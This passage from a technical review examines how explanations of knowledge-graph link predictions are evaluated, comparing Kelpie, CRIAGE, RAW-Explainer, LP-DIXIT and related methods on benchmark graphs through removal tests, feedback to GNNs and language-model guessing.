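A more basic problem is that nobody can apply the definition of sufficiency literally, because training an embedding model on two triples produces meaningless vectors. KGExplainer avoids this by training a GNN to imitate the embedding model. It freezes the vectors of entities more than two steps from the prediction and adds triples that connect the explanation to them. Lonardi and colleagues call this data contamination, because the frozen vectors already contain information from the rest of the graph.

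Kelpie uses a different substitute and tests whether an explanation transfers to other subjects. To test (Princess Marie Anne, hasParent, Louis XIV), it would pick people for whom the model does not rank Anne of Austria first as grandmother, add a triple making each a child of Louis XIV, retrain, and check whether Anne's rank improves. Kelpie averages the result over ten people, which Lonardi and colleagues consider few for a graph the size of FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities. Because the method swaps the subject, it too can return only the first triple of a longer chain.

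### Length and effect together

Removing more triples usually harms the prediction more, so an explainer can improve its score by returning longer explanations. Lonardi and colleagues therefore argue for judging length and effectiveness together. One explanation is better than another only if it is shorter and at least as effective, or more effective and at least as short. If one triple lowers a prediction from rank 1 to 16 and a pair lowers it to 31, neither explanation is better. An explanation is *Pareto optimal* if no other explanation is better.

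They applied this to 50 predictions by an embedding model called ComplEx on FB15k-237. The model had ranked all 50 correct answers first. They removed each explainer's answers and measured how far the ranks fell:

| Explainer | Average length | Average fall in rank | MRR afterwards | Still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% |
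| Kelpie, one triple only | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% |

Kelpie has nearly twice the effect of Data Poisoning but uses almost four times as many triples, so both are Pareto optimal. When Kelpie may return only one triple, its lead disappears, and which method is ahead depends on the measure. Kelpie then changed the rank of 11 predictions, with a total fall of 14 places, while Data Poisoning changed the rank of 10, with a total fall of 15.

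The bottom two rows show that an average can depend on one or two predictions. The AnyBURL Explainer and CRIAGE caused almost the same average fall in rank, but CRIAGE left 96% of predictions in first place and changed only two. Its MRR is consistent with one falling to second place and the other to seventh, and Lonardi and colleagues confirm that one outlier accounts for CRIAGE's average. The AnyBURL Explainer changed seven predictions, nearly all by a single place.

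Even after the triples chosen by the most effective explainer were removed, 36 of the 50 predictions stayed in first place. Either the explainer missed the important triples, or these predictions had enough other evidence without them. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities on a planted graph with unique derivations, but not on FB15k-237.

### Feeding the explanation back to the network

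A GNN makes it possible to test sufficiency without retraining, because the network can take the explanation as its input graph. *RAW-Explainer* uses a four-step protocol:

1. Ask the explainer for a subgraph with at most $k$ triples, where $k$ ranges from 25 to 1,000.
2. Give the trained network only this subgraph.
3. Let it rank all entities as answers to the query.
4. Compute the MRR of the true answers.

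Every explainer gets the same limit, which takes care of the problem of length. The paper tested NBFNet on four real graphs. The table shows some of the resulting MRRs:

| Graph | Limit | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PaGE-Link | Random walk | RAW-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 25 | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.428 | 0.384 | 0.455 |
| | 300 | 0.449 | 0.476 | 0.441 | 0.489 | 0.509 |
| FB15k-237 | 25 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.117 |
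| | 300 | 0.177 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.098 | 0.275 |
| NELL-995 | 25 | 0.316 | 0.277 | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| | 300 | 0.257 | 0.303 | 0.297 | 0.413 | 0.425 |
| YAGO3-10 | 25 | 0.291 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.202 | 0.401 |
| | 300 | 0.341 | 0.386 | 0.308 | 0.403 | 0.487 |

RAW-Explainer trains a small neural network to weight the triples, with a term based on random walks that favors connected ones. It has the highest score in six of the eight rows. More surprisingly, with a limit of 300 triples, the random-walk baseline beats GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PaGE-Link on every graph except the dense FB15k-237. This baseline walks through the graph from the query entity and returns the part it visits most, without using NBFNet.

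On WN18RR, the researchers also tried a stronger random walk that starts from the query entity and the two answers the network ranks highest. Its MRR was within 0.006 of RAW-Explainer's at every limit, so knowing the likely answers and staying near them accounts for almost all of RAW-Explainer's score on this graph. One reason could be that a small subgraph leaves the network few connected candidates to rank. If an explanation contains only Marie Anne, Louis XIV and Anne of Austria, Anne may rank highly whatever relation the query asks about.

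The protocol also rewards explanations that support the true answer, even when the network gives a different one. If NBFNet names the wrong grandmother, an explainer that faithfully returns the triples behind the mistake will probably score worse than one that returns the two hasParent triples. *RAW-Explainer* explicitly describes its evaluation as "phenomenon-focused". Like a comparison with a planted ground truth, it favors evidence that supports the fact.

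In an appendix, the paper measures how closely the explanation reproduces the network's original behaviour. The measure is the absolute difference between the true answer's reciprocal rank on the full graph and on the subgraph, averaged over all queries, so lower is better. On WN18RR with a limit of 300, PaGE-Link scores best, at 0.139, although it has the lowest MRR of the five methods in the table. RAW-Explainer's result gets worse as its explanations grow, from 0.126 with 50 triples to 0.181 with 1,000, while its MRR keeps rising. The extra triples apparently improve the true answer's rank in ways that don't match the network's behaviour on the full graph.

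Another difficulty is that NBFNet was not trained on such small graphs. *RAW-Explainer* shows how sensitive it can be to random deletions from its input. On NELL-995, deleting a tenth of the links lowered the MRR from 0.462 to 0.130. Missing evidence can't be the main cause, because a copy of the network trained with some links left out still scored 0.455 on the same reduced graph. Yet when the original NBFNet received only 25 triples from RAW-Explainer, it scored 0.340, far more than with nine tenths of the graph. This last figure is for test queries and the other three are for validation queries, so they are not strictly comparable. The protocol reduces the problem by treating all explainers alike, but some may produce subgraphs that happen to suit the network better.

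### Helping a language model guess

Barile and colleagues remove the network from the test. In LP-DIXIT, the guessing task described earlier, an explanation scores 1 if it corrects a language model's guess about the link predictor's answer, −1 if it makes a correct guess wrong, and 0 otherwise. The prompt can include solved examples, a short list of entities to choose from, both, or neither.

An average of 0 can mean either that no explanation made a difference or that half of them helped the reader and half misled them. *GRainsaCK*, the software library built on LP-DIXIT, therefore also reports how often each of the three values occurs.

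Single-triple explanations did best on LP-DIXIT, but not on the other tests. In the removal test, Kelpie had the largest effect with an average of four triples. When NBFNet received the explanations, RAW-Explainer's MRR was highest with 1,000 triples on all four graphs. Extra triples may distract a language model, while a GNN needs enough links to pass messages along. An explainer's ranking therefore depends partly on whether the usual length of its explanations suits the test.

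LP-DIXIT scores are also hard to compare between synthetic and real graphs. A language model was probably trained on text about Gabourey Sidibe and can guess her nationality without an explanation, so the explanation scores 0 at best. In a generated graph of imaginary students, the model has no prior information about anyone, so its first guess will usually be wrong and almost any informative triple can score 1. The same explainer could therefore have a high average on the synthetic graph and a low one on the real graph even if its explanations are equally good on both.

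With a single command, *GRainsaCK* trains an embedding model, selects the triples that the model ranks best, runs the explainers and scores their explanations. It includes the explainers CRIAGE, Data Poisoning, Kelpie and Kelpie++, along with planted and real graphs, which it uses for different purposes. *Validation* experiments give the language model the recorded explanations from FrenchRoyalty-200k, FRUNI or FTREE, without running any explainers, to check whether it responds as people would. *Comparison* experiments score the explainers on other graphs, and the paper's examples use samples of DBpedia and YAGO. The paper does not publish a ranking from either type of experiment, though the tool's developers plan to release results.

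The validation of LP-DIXIT has gaps. For FRUNI and FTREE, *GRainsaCK* assumes that every recorded explanation is useful. These two datasets can therefore show whether good explanations help the language model, but not whether bad ones have no effect on it. Only FrenchRoyalty-200k has explanations that people rated as better or worse. Barile reports that LP-DIXIT agreed with human users on that dataset, so the evidence that it works on real graphs in general comes from six family relations among French royalty. d'Amato lists a dedicated user study and a finer-grained score as next steps.

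### Do the tests agree with each other?

If several tests ranked explainers in the same order on real graphs, that order would be a good standard for judging synthetic benchmarks. In *An Empirical Study of the Consistency between Protocols for Evaluating Explanations*, Barile, d'Amato and colleagues compared three tests using an explainer called CrossE and two versions of its successor, SemanticCrossE. All three explainers explain a link by a path of one or two triples between its entities, but they differ in how they measure the similarity of relations.

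The first test removes the explanations, retrains the model, and measures how far the MRR falls. The second, called recall, is the share of predictions for which the explainer finds any path. It is unrelated to the recall used for planted explanations. The third, support, counts similar cases elsewhere in the graph. For instance, a path through a parent would gain support if a similar person had the same kinds of link and path.

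Barile and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model, graph and explainer, using three embedding models and two real graphs. Across all 18, the correlations between the retraining results and the other two measures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and they concluded that the tests are consistent overall. But the correlations varied a lot between subsets. The correlation between the fall in MRR and support was 0.96 for the embedding model ConvE but −0.96 for TransE. By graph, it was 0.82 on DB100K, a sample of DBpedia, and 0.17 on YAGO4-20.

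These correlations mix differences between explainers with differences between models and graphs. For TransE, all three explainers had between 12,000 and 15,000 supports on DB100K and between 5,000 and 7,600 on YAGO4-20, while the fall in MRR was about 0.37 on the first graph and 0.49 on the second. The negative correlation therefore mostly reflects a difference between the two graphs. To find out whether the tests would choose the same explainer, we have to compare the three explainers on the same model and graph. The published figures give these winners:

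| Model and graph | Retraining | Recall | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, DB100K | CrossE | Semantic | Semantic |
| ConvE, DB100K | Cosine | Semantic | Cosine |
| ComplEx, DB100K | CrossE | Cosine | Cosine |
| TransE, YAGO4-20 | Semantic | Semantic | Cosine |
| ConvE, YAGO4-20 | Semantic | Semantic | Semantic |
| ComplEx, YAGO4-20 | Semantic | Semantic | Cosine |

("Cosine" and "Semantic" are the two versions of SemanticCrossE.) Retraining and support have the same winner in two cases out of six, as we would expect if each picked at random among three explainers. Retraining and recall have the same winner in three cases, all on YAGO4-20, where the correlation was close to zero, and none on DB100K, where it was strong. Some margins are tiny, so the winners could easily change if the experiment were repeated, and the study therefore provides little evidence that the tests favor the same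 explainer.

The retraining figures are also hard to interpret. With ConvE on YAGO4-20, CrossE found an explanation for only about 0.1% of the 16,655 correct predictions, or roughly 17. Yet removing the explanations and retraining lowered the MRR from 1 to 0.435. If this average covers all 16,655 predictions, deleting the explanations of 17 can hardly have caused the fall. The retraining itself is a more likely cause, because a new model will not rank all the same answers first, even on unchanged data. If the average covers only the explained predictions, it depends on very few cases. Retraining with nothing removed would have shown how much of the fall to expect anyway.

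### The same explainers on both kinds of graph

Zhang and colleagues scored GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PaGE-Link against planted paths in two graphs. In a separate study, *RAW-Explainer* fed the three methods' explanations to NBFNet on real graphs. On both graphs with planted paths, PaGE-Link scored far higher than the other two, and PGExplainer had the lowest AUC. On the real graphs, when explanations were limited to 300 triples, PGExplainer beat the other two on every graph, and PaGE-Link came last on all but NELL-995. When the limit was 25 triples, PaGE-Link was the best of the three only on YAGO3-10.

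Too many other things changed between the studies to conclude that planted graphs give the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues tested an R-GCN and measured the overlap with planted paths, while *RAW-Explainer* tested NBFNet and measured the rank of the true answer. *RAW-Explainer* also cut PaGE-Link's path searches short, and trained the method on only a fifth of YAGO3-10 because of memory limits. PaGE-Link's scoring formula favours planted paths, which could also account for part of the reversal.

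Changing the network can reorder the three explainers. *RAW-Explainer* repeated its test on NELL-995 with RED-GNN, another path-based network. With a limit of 25 triples, GNNExplainer fell from first among the three to last, and its MRR dropped from 0.316 to 0.166. PaGE-Link moved from second to first. So even for one real graph, the explainers have no single correct order that a synthetic benchmark could predict.

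A fairer comparison would change only the type of link and keep the network, the explainers and the measure the same. The Freebase version of LogInfer would suit this because it contains both planted and ordinary links in the same graph. Researchers could train one network on it, then rank the explainers on each type of link by feeding their explanations back to that network. For the planted links, they could also score the same explanations against the derivations. If this produced a different ranking from the feedback test, the feedback test's ranking for the ordinary links would be doubtful too.
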